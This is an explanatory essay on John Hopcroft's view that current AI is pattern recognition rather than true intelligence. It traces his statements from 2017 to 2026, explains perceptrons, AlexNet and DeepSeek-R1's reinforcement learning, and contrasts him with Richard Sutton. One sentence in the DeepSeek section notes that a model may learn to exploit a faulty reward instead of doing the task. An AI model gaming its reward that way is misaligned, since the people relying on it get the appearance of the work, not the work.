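# John Hopcroft's claim that current AI is pattern recognition, not true intelligence

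## Who is John Hopcroft, and what has he said about the limits of AI?

John Edward Hopcroft is an American theoretical computer scientist, born in Seattle in October 1939. He and Robert Tarjan won the 1986 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving problems) and data structures (ways of arranging information so that a program can use it quickly), according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *John E. Hopcroft*. He earned his doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford, taught for three years at Princeton and moved in 1967 to Cornell University, where he is now professor emeritus. He became an honorary professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2011 and has spent about six months of each year in China since mid-2021, according to the university's *John Hopcroft*, a profile first published in China Daily. The university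 named a computer science centre after him, and he also directs Peking University's Center on Frontiers of Computing Studies.

Hopcroft holds that present-day AI recognises patterns, and that this falls short of intelligence. Pattern recognition means using regularities found in examples to categorise an input or predict what goes with it. A program that sorts photographs into cats and cars does this. Most such programs today use deep learning, in which engineers train a network of many layers of simple units by adjusting numerical weights until it makes few errors on the examples. Developers train large language models, the deep networks behind systems like ChatGPT, to predict text, and then usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems.

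Symbolic AI, the older rival to pattern recognition, uses facts and logical rules that people write out themselves. According to lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), it dominated AI from the 1950s to the late 1980s. Hand-written rules suited chess, but nobody could write a workable set for classifying images or translating between languages. Hopcroft compares pattern recognition favorably with this logic-based approach but unfavorably with understanding.

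Hopcroft has made many of his remarks on the subject in China, most prominently at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. FJUT's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018), a Fujian university's collection of speeches from the September 2018 conference, opens with Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba. WAIC has since become a diplomatic event as well as a trade one. Geopolitechs (2025) reported that China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in his 2025 keynote there. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July, and the future of education was among its main themes, according to *教育如何应对人工智能大考* (2026), an article in the People's Daily (人民日报).

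### First statements, 2017 to 2019

The physicist Nana Liu talked to Hopcroft in 2017 at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, a yearly meeting in Germany between prizewinners and young researchers. Her account, *The deep learning revolution with John Hopcroft* (Heidelberg Laureate Forum, 2017), quotes him as saying that "deep learning is pattern recognition". He said it works on the shape of an image and does not abstract the function of the thing in it. For example, a network can find bicycles in photographs, but it cannot infer that the seat is there for someone to sit on. When Liu asked whether more data would fix this, Hopcroft was firm that it would not, even if the data included videos of people riding.

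Hopcroft was also optimistic, and told Liu that "another revolution in 40 years" might achieve this. Liu's quotation is slightly ungrammatical here and may well have been copied from a slide. *An Introduction to AI and Deep Learning* (Hopcroft, 2018), his slides for a talk at Beijing Normal University in July 2018, uses nearly the same words.

Those slides are his bluntest written statement. Under the heading "Is Artificial Intelligence Real?" he wrote "No!" and explained that current AI is "pattern recognition in high dimensional space", meaning that programs sort long lists of numbers without extracting the essence of an object or understanding its function. The 40-year forecast follows. A later slide, on chess, adds that some tasks that seem to require intelligence need only computing power and a lot of data. It ends, "Computers are doing more and more things that one thought required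 intelligence." So as early as 2018 he expected machines to keep taking over such tasks, and he did not treat each success as evidence of intelligence. This makes his position harder to refute with a benchmark score, and the only test he names that could refute it is whether a program grasps what an object is for.

He gave a lecture with the same title at Peking University on 19 January 2019. The abstract, in Peking University's *Distinguished Lecture Series-Professor John Hopcroft* (2019), includes the phrase "there is little understanding of why deep learning works". This refers to the understanding of researchers, who could build networks that worked but had no good theory of why. Many people in the field agreed, and Sejnowski (2020) made the same complaint in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*. A machine could be intelligent without anyone knowing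 how it works, as human beings are, so the abstract is no evidence for or against Hopcroft's claim that current AI lacks true intelligence.

In these years Hopcroft was most interested in the missing theory. In *Research in deep learning*, his slides for the 2019 Heidelberg forum, he compared the situation to early aviation, when airplanes flew before anyone had worked out aerodynamics (Hopcroft, 2019). He also showed how a tiny change to a picture of a cat can make a network label it as a tree or a horse, and suggested this weakness may come from the geometry of high-dimensional space. He did not say in the slides whether AI is intelligent. The forum keeps videos of his lectures from 2016 to 2019.

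### The 2020 interview and the phrase "true intelligence"

Hopcroft's clearest statement appeared in *National Science Review* on 7 February 2020. The interview, Zhao and Hu's *John Hopcroft's views on China's education* (2020), was mostly about universities. Near the end, they mentioned talk of a coming "AI winter", a period of declining interest and funding, and asked whether he expected one. He said he did not, because AI already had too many uses, in medicine, finance and manufacturing among others. He thought it would become a basic technique for everybody, like mathematics.

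Then, unprompted, he added the qualification that AI "is not real intelligence; it is pattern recognition at this stage". He said it could recognise images and translate, but could not understand "the functions and contents of the objects". Getting machines to do that would be another great revolution, he said, and no one yet knew how to bring it about, "but I believe we can fix it within 40 years".

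This is a question-and-answer text in English, so apart from ordinary editing the words are his own, which makes it the best source for the claim. The wording "not true intelligence" does not appear in his slides, quoted remarks or interviews between 2017 and 2026, in English or in the Chinese reports. The most likely explanation is translation, because the Chinese phrase 真正的智能 can become either "real intelligence" or "true intelligence" in English, and the 2020 interview has a Chinese version by Feng Lifei of *China Science Daily*. "Not true intelligence" is therefore a fair paraphrase of something Hopcroft said, but it should not be in quotation marks. People who repeat it also tend to drop "at this stage", which changes the claim. Hopcroft was describing the AI of 2020, which he predicted would be overtaken by about 2060, and was not saying that machines can never be intelligent.

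The Chinese version has also caused a problem with dates. *图灵奖得主：未来AI将是每个人都应掌握的基本技能，就像现在的数学一样* (赵 and 胡, 2026), posted on the Chinese portal Sina on 21 September 2026, is a repost of the 2020 interview, though it looks like news. The headline, about AI becoming a basic skill like mathematics, comes from Hopcroft's answer about the AI winter. The text describes the conversation as recent and gives his age as 81, though he was two weeks short of 87 when it was posted. Anyone who cites the repost as his current opinion is applying remarks about the AI of 2020, before ChatGPT existed, to the AI of 2026.

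### After ChatGPT

Hopcroft's next dated appearance in Shanghai, on 19 June 2021, adds little. The abstract for *The importance of Computer Science and AI to the future* (Hopcroft, 2021) describes a planned half-hour talk on the information revolution, a short history of the field and some future directions, but does not discuss intelligence.

Hopcroft's appearance on *Voice*, a lecture programme on China's state television, is harder to use. Trevor and Pu's *Turing Award Winner John Hopcroft Shares Wisdom on CCTV's Voice*, undated but written after he joined Peking University in 2017, reports him as saying that hard rules govern AI and that it is incapable of deeper learning, so it should never develop beyond human understanding. This is all paraphrase, and the only direct quotations are about balancing a technology's benefits against its harms. "Hard rules" describes symbolic AI and fits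 badly with everything Hopcroft has said about deep learning, which gets its behaviour from examples. The "never" also contradicts his 40-year forecast. The paraphrase is probably inaccurate, so it is weak evidence of his views.

In July 2023, months after ChatGPT came out, Hopcroft sat on a panel at Shanghai Jiao Tong University with two other Turing Award winners, Andrew Yao and Adi Shamir. China Daily's *Turing Award winners talk with university students* (2023) quotes him only as saying that the revolution brought great opportunities and that "it's hard to predict exactly what will happen". The article's sceptical claim, that machine learning still cannot do inventive or deep thinking, comes from Shamir, not Hopcroft.

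Hopcroft explained ChatGPT in the slides for a talk he gave at NYU Shanghai on 25 October, almost certainly in 2023, since he used 2022 and 2023 as his examples of what the system would and would not know. The university also put a video of the talk online. *Behind the Scenes of a University Education* starts from the problem that the internet is too large to store, even after compression that preserves every detail. Lossy compression discards some of the detail, as a small copy of a photograph does, and leaves what Hopcroft called the "essence of documents". From this the system learns how novels, recipes, obituaries and computer code are put together, and it can produce a new one on request, though the details may be wrong.

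In 2018 Hopcroft complained that AI programs do not extract the essence of an object, but five years later he credited ChatGPT with keeping the essence of a document. Both statements can be true, since a program might keep the gist of every text about bicycles without understanding what a seat is for. Still, the later statement is a real concession about what statistical methods can extract from data, and Hopcroft does not seem to have explained publicly how it fits with his earlier view.

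Hopcroft still held this view in 2025. In April he visited Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, where Yeung (2025), in *Turing awardee shares insights*, reports (in paraphrase) only his advice about education and keeping up with a fast-changing technology. On 28 May he repeated the claim in its strongest form, in a lecture at Peking University's Yenching Academy. His co-speaker, the computer scientist Chen Baoquan, asked whether AI would become intelligent. Yenching Academy's *Education in the AI Age* (2025) quotes his reply: "The only 'intelligence' related to AI is in the name." He added that the rest was solely pattern recognition and statistics that compress a great deal of data.

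The academy hosted the event and wrote the account, so the quotation may have been edited. Unlike the 2020 version, it mentions compression as well as pattern recognition, presumably because of ChatGPT, and it omits "at this stage" and the 40 years. We can't tell from one event whether he had hardened his view or was just giving a short answer in front of an audience. The same account paraphrases him as admitting that researchers have no definition of intelligence. That is an awkward admission right after saying that AI has no intelligence, and it suggests that his claim rests on particular abilities he thinks AI lacks.

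The last of these statements before WAIC 2026 came in December 2025, at a science forum in Guangzhou. He told Hu (2025), in *John Hopcroft*, a short article for the *21st Century Business Herald*, that despite ChatGPT's popularity "I have no inclination to use it at present". Hu paraphrases him as tracing ChatGPT to information compression and saying that no one had expected such applications to come out of it. He meant this as praise, an example of research succeeding along a path that most people thought hopeless. At the same forum he told Dai (2025), in *Should students use AI for homework?*, that AI can produce a student's essay but cannot replace the learning the essay is for. His lack of interest in using ChatGPT affects how much weight to give his opinion of it, because by his own account he was judging large language models from their principles and not from daily use, at a time when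 they were changing every few months.

### The WAIC 2026 speech

Hopcroft spoke at WAIC on 17 July 2026. There seems to be no account in either language of him speaking at an earlier WAIC, going back to the first in 2018, so any version of the claim attributed to a WAIC speech must come from the 2026 one.

The fullest report is 界面新闻's *图灵奖得主霍普克罗夫特：人工智能还将发生更多、更具颠覆性的重大变化* (2026), from the business news site Jiemian, and it is mostly paraphrase. Hopcroft began with the industrial revolution, which two centuries ago ended an economy of small farms and created large companies, painfully for many people. He said the information revolution is bigger and deeper, and that countries need strategies for steering it. Until 2012 AI was an academic subject with few uses outside universities. Then Geoffrey Hinton, who has since won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, won the ImageNet contest in image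 recognition, and AI grew into a field that employs millions. Hopcroft's slides from 2018 show the error rate falling from 25% to 15% in a single year, which is why the result made such an impression.

He dated the second big change to 2015, when researchers tried to compress the content of the internet, and credited that effort with leading to ChatGPT and large language models. He argued that more fundamental changes will probably follow. Since nobody can foresee them, a national strategy has to be able to absorb surprises, and he thought the best way to do that is to educate people who can explore new directions. He spent the rest of the speech on how to educate them, recommending that countries judge universities by their teaching instead of their research rankings and give academics time to follow their curiosity.

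A second report, 金's (2026) *图灵奖得主：应对AI的不可预知，关键是要培养这类人才*, appeared the next day on the business news service Yicai and quotes Hopcroft directly more often, though in Chinese. In it, he says the information revolution will have a far greater impact than the industrial revolution. On the day of the speech, Yicai Global (2026) posted two sentences in his original English, including the remark that "AI is evolving rapidly, so those strategies must be resilient to change". He repeated the point to 有 (2026) in *图灵奖获得者：中国将在人工智能领域发挥重要作用*, a video interview for the state news agency Xinhua. He talked mainly about education in his interview with the *21st Century Business Herald*, 新浪财经's *21专访图灵奖得主霍普克罗夫特* (2026).

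None of this coverage reports Hopcroft saying that AI is not intelligent. He mentions pattern recognition once, in a remark about Hinton. He said that before 2012 AI was a small theoretical branch of computer science whose researchers relied mainly on logic, and that Hinton then showed that pattern recognition matters far more than traditional logical methods. Both long reports paraphrase the remark in almost identical Chinese, so the two reporters were probably working from the same interpreter or prepared text.

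The remark is praise, though someone who already knew the 2020 interview could easily take "pattern recognition" as a put-down. Hopcroft was telling his Shanghai audience that pattern recognition beat logic and changed the world economy, and he offered Hinton as a model of what curiosity can achieve. Others in the field give the same account. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe a move from hand-coded symbols to representations that a network learns for itself. In *Towards an AI Course Based on Neural Networks*, Wollowski wants AI teaching to start from pattern recognition instead of symbol manipulation.

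## What does it mean to call deep learning pattern recognition?

In his July 2018 slides, Hopcroft answered "No!" to the question of whether AI is real. The slides begin with the smallest part of deep learning, a single threshold logic unit. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and understanding it is enough to grasp most of what he means by "pattern recognition in high dimensional space".

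### A single unit

A threshold logic unit takes in a list of numbers, which Hopcroft calls a pattern. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Training changes only the weights.

The idea is an old one at Hopcroft's own university. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned in this way, at Cornell in the late 1950s with Navy money, according to course notes from the U.S. Naval Academy. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, give the training rule in full. First, put a constant 1 in front of every pattern. The weight on that 1 does the job of the threshold, so the unit can simply answer yes whenever its total score is above zero. Then go through the examples one at a time:

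- If the unit answers correctly, leave the weights alone.
- If it rejects a "yes" pattern, add that pattern to the weights.
- If it accepts a "no" pattern, subtract that pattern from the weights.

Suppose two examples each consist of the constant 1 and two measurements. Pattern a = (1, 2, 1) is a "yes" and pattern b = (1, 1, 2) is a "no". The weights start at (0, 0, 0), so a scores 0 and the unit wrongly rejects it. Adding a makes the weights (1, 2, 1). Now b scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the unit wrongly accepts it. Subtracting b makes the weights (0, 1, -1). With these weights, a scores 1 and b scores -1. Both answers are right, so training stops.

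The final weights are a minus b. Hopcroft states the general point in a note on one slide: "Weight vector is a linear combination of the patterns". This means that if the weights start from zero, they are always a sum of training patterns, each multiplied by some number. So the unit's score for a new case is the case's overlap with a minus its overlap with b, where overlap is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. In effect the unit answers yes to anything that overlaps more with a than with b, which is pattern recognition in a very literal sense.

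But the weights (0, 1, -1) also amount to a rule, "the first measurement exceeds the second". Nobody wrote that rule, and it applies to cases that were not in the unit's training data. A case measuring 7 and 3 scores 4, and a case measuring 3 and 10 scores -7. Both descriptions are true of the same three numbers, so "it only matches patterns" and "it has learned a rule" do not always conflict.

Hinton and colleagues point out that the procedure is guaranteed to find weights that get every training case right, if such weights exist. The guarantee doesn't extend to other cases. If the weights in the example had started at (-3, 2, 0), the unit would have classified a and b correctly from the start, and its weights would never have changed. Its rule would then have been "the first measurement exceeds 1.5". For a case measuring 5 and 9, that rule gives yes and the earlier one gives no, and the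 two examples don't determine which is right. Generalisation, meaning correct performance on cases outside the training set, therefore depends on more than fitting the examples.

### What more layers add

A single unit can only separate its cases with a straight cut. According to the Naval Academy notes, the Navy had expected perceptrons to read and write within about a year, but in the 1960s Marvin Minsky published a book proving this limit. For example, suppose the answer is yes when a measurement is -2 or 2 but no when it is 0. No single cut on the number line separates the yeses from the no. If you add the square of the measurement as a second number, the cases become (-2, 4), (2, 4) and (0, 0), and a cut at 2 on the second number separates them.

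If the data cannot be separated, the next step in Hopcroft's slides is to map them to a space with more dimensions, where they can be. The new space may even have infinitely many dimensions. A program can still compute the score, because it depends only on the overlaps between patterns, which can be calculated without writing out the patterns in the larger space. A function that gives these overlaps directly is called a kernel. Kernels are the basis of support vector machines, which Hopcroft presents just before deep learning.

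With a kernel, a person chooses the new space in advance, whereas a deep network learns it. The outputs of the first layer of units become the inputs of the second, and so on, so each layer redescribes the data for the next. The training rule for a single unit no longer works, because nobody can say what the right output is for a unit in the middle. Engineers instead use backpropagation, which calculates how the error at the end would change if each weight moved slightly. They then move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this over many small batches of examples. Units in deep networks give graded outputs because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves a strict yes-or-no output the same, which would give backpropagation no change to measure.

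### AlexNet and the move away from hand-written knowledge

Hinton's 2012 ImageNet win, which Hopcroft praised in Shanghai, came from a network called AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe its eight layers of units and 60 million adjustable numbers in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards sold for video games.

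AlexNet is a concrete example of Hopcroft's "high dimensional space". Each photograph enters as 150,528 numbers, one for each colour at each pixel of a 224 by 224 grid, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The last hidden layer represents the photograph as 4,096 numbers. In that smaller space, photographs of elephants lie close together even when the poses differ and the images have little in common pixel by pixel. A final layer then gives a probability to each of 1,000 labels. Depth mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

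The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The AlexNet entry was wrong 15.3% of the time and the runner-up 26.2%. According to the table in Hopcroft's slides, the winning error rate had fallen to 3.57% by 2015, compared with 5% for a trained human.

The runner-up to AlexNet also learned from examples, but it used image features that researchers had designed by hand. AlexNet's win was therefore not a victory over symbolic AI, which relies on logical rules, although Hopcroft came close to describing it that way at WAIC. It overturned the belief that a person who understands vision has to design a large part of the system. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference had earlier rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, because a network that learned everything from data offered no insight into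 how to design a vision system. They reply that, given enough data and computing power, "learning beats programming for complicated tasks" that require combining many noisy clues.

That argument also applied beyond vision, and it was bad for symbolic AI, which depends on people writing knowledge down. In *Neurons spike back*, a history of symbolic AI and neural networks, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) describe how the symbolic researchers had long mocked and ostracised neural networks. The positions then reversed. In December 2018, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, an essay in the science magazine Nautilus, complained that "virtually all the attention" had gone to deep learning since 2012, and argued that AI would need both deep learning and symbols.

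### What Hopcroft studied himself

Hopcroft researched these networks as well as teaching them. His slides list questions that interested him, including what individual units learn, how this changes during training, and whether two networks that start from different weights learn the same things. The last question also arises in the tiny example above, where two starting points led to different rules.

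Hopcroft and four colleagues had already tried to answer this question in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), on which he was the last author. They trained four networks modelled on AlexNet, using the same design and photographs and varying only the random starting weights. All four reached nearly the same accuracy, with between 58.65% and 58.84% of their first guesses correct. The researchers then showed the networks the same set of test photographs, recorded how strongly each unit responded, and looked for pairs of units in different networks whose responses rose and fell together. For one-to-one pairing, they cited an algorithm that Hopcroft had published with Richard Karp in 1973.

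Some units in one network had nearly perfect counterparts in another, while others had none. In the first layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5 (1 is a perfect match). The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. *Agent Embeddings* (2018), a later paper that borrowed the method, summarises the result as showing that networks reliably relearn simple edge detectors, while features closer to meaning sometimes differ.

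A feature captured by one unit in one network may be spread over several units in another, so a unit without a partner does not prove that the other network lacks the feature. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted mix of units in another. In the first two layers a few units were usually enough, about five on average in the first and two or three in the second. So the networks had learned much the same information there but divided it up differently. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor, and the researchers did not know why. The study illustrates Hopcroft's complaint about the lack of theory. It compared networks with each other, not with human concepts, so it is not direct evidence of whether a network grasps what an object is for.

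Two other items in the slides are closer to his scepticism. One shows a photograph of the Cornell campus redrawn in the style of the Chinese painter Wu Guanzhong. According to the speaker's notes, the network did this "knowing nothing about Chinese painting" and even rendered trees and grass, which the original painting does not contain. The other comes from 2016 work with Kun He and Yang Wang, in which networks with random weights and no training could still transfer a style. If an untrained network can do that, a striking picture is poor evidence that a network has understood anything, and these results may have contributed to Hopcroft's scepticism.

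### Does the label fit language models?

AlexNet sorts photographs under 1,000 labels, and a large language model does something formally similar with text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to give a probability to every token that could come next. When the network gives the real next token a low probability, backpropagation adjusts the weights to raise it. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs again. Learning to predict the next token is the first stage of training, called pre-training, and it is clearly pattern recognition.

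But the scale is very different. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from a model with 671 billion adjustable numbers, pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Predicting the next token is also a broader task than it sounds. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", a network could store the answer 408, if the sum occurs often enough in its training text, or it could develop some way of multiplying, which would work for every such sum. The training objective rewards any method that predicts well, so you cannot infer from the objective which method a particular network has found.

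The DeepSeek paper is mainly about a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. For the experimental version, R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues used problems whose answers a simple program could check, either by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running computer code on test cases. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for laying out its answer in the required format. The researchers gave it no worked solutions to copy at this stage.

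For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. The method scores each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the average of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread):

advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the other 12 receive 0, leaving the format reward aside. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about -0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model has nothing to learn from. The method can therefore only build on successes the model already achieves occasionally.

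R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The released model, R1, scored 79.8% after a longer process that mixed reinforcement learning with further training on examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (a 2024 survey, since updated) reports that one stage used about 800,000 examples. These results date from January 2025, so they don't show the method's present limit.

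R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it to do so at this stage. Guo and colleagues note that the pre-training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, which let the model produce plausible attempts for the reward to select from. Part of the gain probably came from the reward making common a pattern of checking that the model had already seen, but this doesn't explain all of it. Pre-training rewards text that resembles what people wrote, whereas this stage rewards text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not anyone ever wrote anything like it.

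Hopcroft's 2023 explanation of ChatGPT as lossy compression describes pre-training well but does not cover this second stage. The term "pattern recognition" can still include it, because the program still produces one likely token after another, but a term used that broadly rules out little. The second stage also has limits. Guo and colleagues found it hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, and a model may learn to exploit a faulty reward instead of doing the task.

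### How a system learns and what it can compute

"Pattern recognition" describes how a network gets its weights, but it is much less informative about what the network then does with them. The threshold logic unit, the basic component of pattern recognition, is also a basic component of logic. If a unit has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, with weights of 1 on both and -1.5 on the constant, its score is above zero only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical operation AND. Changing -1.5 to -0.5 gives OR, and a negative weight on a single input gives NOT. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, people can build any logic circuit from such units, and even a whole computer.

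Even if a network could compute something, training may not find the right weights. What a network can compute is also limited. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Lecture Notes* explain that a network of threshold units in which signals only move forward computes a fixed function and has no memory. Adding loops gives it a finite memory and makes it equivalent to a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that is weaker than a general computer. Automata are one of Hopcroft's specialities. A language model gets round part of this limit by writing. Each token it produces becomes input for the next run, so an intermediate result written early is still available hundreds of tokens later. This is probably one reason why longer answers were associated with better scores in R1-Zero.

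Hopcroft's conclusion that AI programs do not understand the function of an object therefore also requires the premise that training on examples does not produce weights that represent what a bicycle seat is for. His slides state this without arguing for it. It may have been true of the image networks of 2018, which were trained only to name what was in a photograph. But a language model's training text includes many descriptions of people sitting on things, so researchers cannot determine from the training method alone whether the model represents what a seat is for. They have to test it on unfamiliar problems or examine its internal workings.

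## How does Hopcroft compare AI with human intelligence, and who agrees with him?

Hopcroft sometimes explains what AI lacks by comparing it with a child. At the 2018 Heidelberg forum, he described reading a Richard Scarry picture book to his two-year-old daughter and pointing out simple drawings, such as houses and cars. Later, on a walk, she pointed to a real fire truck, which surprised him because she had learned about fire trucks from a cartoon. According to *Is your 2-year-old smarter than your computer?* (Wright, 2018), he called this "something we need to figure out how to train networks to do".

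Hopcroft doesn't seem to have put numbers on the comparison, but his slides from that July allow a rough one. The ImageNet contest supplied about 1,200 photographs per category, while the girl apparently needed one drawing. She also had to recognize a real vehicle from a drawing, whereas the contest tested networks on other photographs.

The comparison is a little unfair, because AlexNet started from random weights and the girl had been looking at the world for two years. Hopcroft told Zhao and Hu in 2020 that the first two years of life are a more important stage of education than any school, because that is when the brain learns how to learn. It would be fairer to compare a two-year-old with a network that engineers had already trained on many other things and then showed one picture of a fire truck. Hopcroft knew that people were working on this kind of problem (one of his 2018 slides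 is headed "Learning from a single image"), but his anecdote doesn't show whether the child would do better than such a network.

Wright calls the girl's ability "uniquely human", a stronger claim than any she quotes from Hopcroft. She also quotes Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, who agreed that machines generalise badly but added that everyone who had made predictions about AI had been wrong. Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?*, also published before ChatGPT, similarly contrasts the statistical patterns AI detects with problems four-year-olds solve easily.

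Hopcroft makes a bolder claim about people with his bicycle example. Nana Liu, who interviewed him for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in 2017, objected that someone from a remote tribe who had never seen a bicycle might not know what the seat was for either. He replied that humans would work it out anyway, because "there is something extra the human brain can do". He did not say what the extra thing was or cite an experiment. People might be able to work it out because they have bodies and have sat on things all their lives, but Hopcroft did not make that argument.

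At Peking University in May 2025, Hopcroft came closest to naming the abilities AI lacks, after admitting that researchers have no definition of intelligence. Yenching Academy paraphrases him as mentioning two. The first is dealing with the unknown. In his example, an untrained dog freezes when it meets an unfamiliar danger in a forest, but a human may react promptly. He conceded that not all humans may have this ability, which makes it an awkward test for machines. The second is learning from mistakes. He said people reflect on an error and adjust, but AI corrects itself through labelled data and repeated changes to the algorithm, without understanding what went wrong. This describes an image classifier in training well, but it fits R1-Zero less well, since that model began checking its own work in the middle of an answer.

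Hopcroft seems to give little weight to problem-solving skill when he compares AI with human intelligence. Trevor and Pu paraphrase him as saying on Chinese television that AI, in the right hands, solves problems far better than humans can. The paraphrase is unreliable in other respects, but this part agrees with his 2018 slide on chess.

### Education and the Moon landing

In an interview connected with WAIC 2026, which 新浪财经 posted as a short video, Hopcroft said that humans are the only species able to educate their offspring. He credited education with the technology that took people to the Moon and back safely, and said no other species could do anything so complex.

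He had made the same point in May 2025, when he attributed the idea to Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist and another Turing Award winner. Valiant's 2024 book *The Importance of Being Educable* uses "educability" to mean the ability to learn from experience, learn from what others teach, and apply the two together. *Higher Education Reform and Development in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Zhu and Hopcroft, 2025), a published conversation between Hopcroft and the education scholar Zhu Yongxin, also lists the Chinese term for educability as a keyword.

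Yenching Academy reports that Hopcroft called educating one another the aspect of intelligence that separates humans from other species. This remark compares people with animals, not with AI. To use it against AI, he would also have to show that machines cannot learn from teaching or pass on what they know, and he has not argued either. Valiant's definition does not limit educability to living things, and a large language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote, often to teach.

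The claim is also too strong as a statement about animals. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported in *Science* in 2006 that adult meerkats teach pups to handle scorpions, first giving them dead ones, then disabled ones and finally live ones. But meerkats do not add to the lesson over hundreds of generations, as humans had to do to reach the Moon. Hopcroft probably meant something like this difference.

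### A teacher's care and a student's curiosity

Hopcroft's remarks about AI in schools are mostly about its effect on teaching, not how it compares with human intelligence. He told Hu in December 2025 that only the blackboard and the printing press have truly transformed education, and that AI will assist teachers, not replace them. At Peking University, he said he had once expected television to change the classroom, but that it turned out to be a tool for one-way instruction.

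His reason is that a teacher cares about the student. At the same event, Chen Baoquan told him about a school in Kansas where children spend two hours a day with an AI tutor and the rest on sports, handicrafts and their own projects. Hopcroft accepted that AI can deliver the knowledge well but thought the experiment left out the core of education, a person who cares how the student develops.

He applies the same standard to human teachers. He told Zhao and Hu that the teachers at his Catholic elementary school had only just finished high school, but that their lack of a degree was "totally unimportant" because they wanted him to learn. By this standard, a brilliant lecturer who is indifferent to students is a bad teacher. Hopcroft could therefore keep his view of AI tutors even if AI became intelligent, so that view does not support his claim that AI isn't intelligent.

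Hopcroft's remarks about curiosity concern motivation. He told CGTN's *Turing Award laureate* (2025) that the core mission of education is to help students discover what they enjoy. At WAIC 2026, according to Yicai, he said he had asked several Nobel laureates for their strategy for success, and they all told him they had simply explored what they loved. In his talk at NYU Shanghai, he argued that universities should hire curious researchers because they will follow new directions as they appear and update their courses. In all these cases he recommends curiosity to people and institutions and does not list it as something machines lack.

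The NYU Shanghai slides contain one example of what Hopcroft values in human learning. A teacher once asked him how to find the area of a circle without knowing pi. He drew small squares inside the circle and counted them, then noticed that smaller squares gave a better answer. When he learned the definition of a limit in college, he recognised it as a formal version of an idea he already had. He used the story to show that students learn more than the technical content of a lesson, and did not apply it to AI.

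### Richard Sutton at the same conference

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, spoke at the opening of WAIC 2026 on 17 July. A Chinese transcript appeared on Sina two days later under the title *萨顿：现在的 AI 还不算真智能* (2026) ("Sutton: today's AI does not yet count as true intelligence"). In it he says that recent advances still seem to be large-scale pattern recognition, that people should not confuse computation with intelligence, and that AI is not yet real intelligence, or real autonomous intelligence.

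The Turing Award winner who told WAIC 2026 that AI is pattern recognition and not true intelligence was Sutton, not Hopcroft. Hopcroft's only reported use of "pattern recognition" there was in praise of Hinton. Someone who remembers the claim as coming from Hopcroft's WAIC speech may well have mixed up the two men, especially as Hopcroft had said nearly the same thing in 2020.

Sutton's reasons differ from Hopcroft's. Sutton went through several definitions of intelligence, including behaving like a person, acquiring and using knowledge and skills, and the computational part of achieving goals. He defines it as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. He also cited an older idea, attributed in the transcript to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, that having a mind means reaching the same end by different means.

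That is probably an interpreter's or editor's mistake for William James, who made this point in *The Principles of Psychology* in 1890. James wrote that iron filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card placed in between and stay there, whereas Romeo will climb over a wall between him and Juliet or find another way round. Romeo can change his path as much as he needs to while keeping the same goal, but the filings' path is fixed.

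On this view, large language models fail because they have no goals. Sutton said they receive no reward that indicates whether one action is better than another, and they cannot tell true from false because they do not test their predictions against experience. As reported, the claim about reward is wrong, since R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers. He may have meant that these rewards come from problems set by people, and that the model does not keep learning from its own experience of the world. He also said that current models cannot discover knowledge for themselves, which we can check against what they have produced since.

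Sutton and Hopcroft therefore agree that current AI is not truly intelligent, but different evidence would change their minds. Hopcroft might call a program intelligent if it knew what every object was for, even if it had no goals, but Sutton would not.

### Causes, cognition and tacit knowledge

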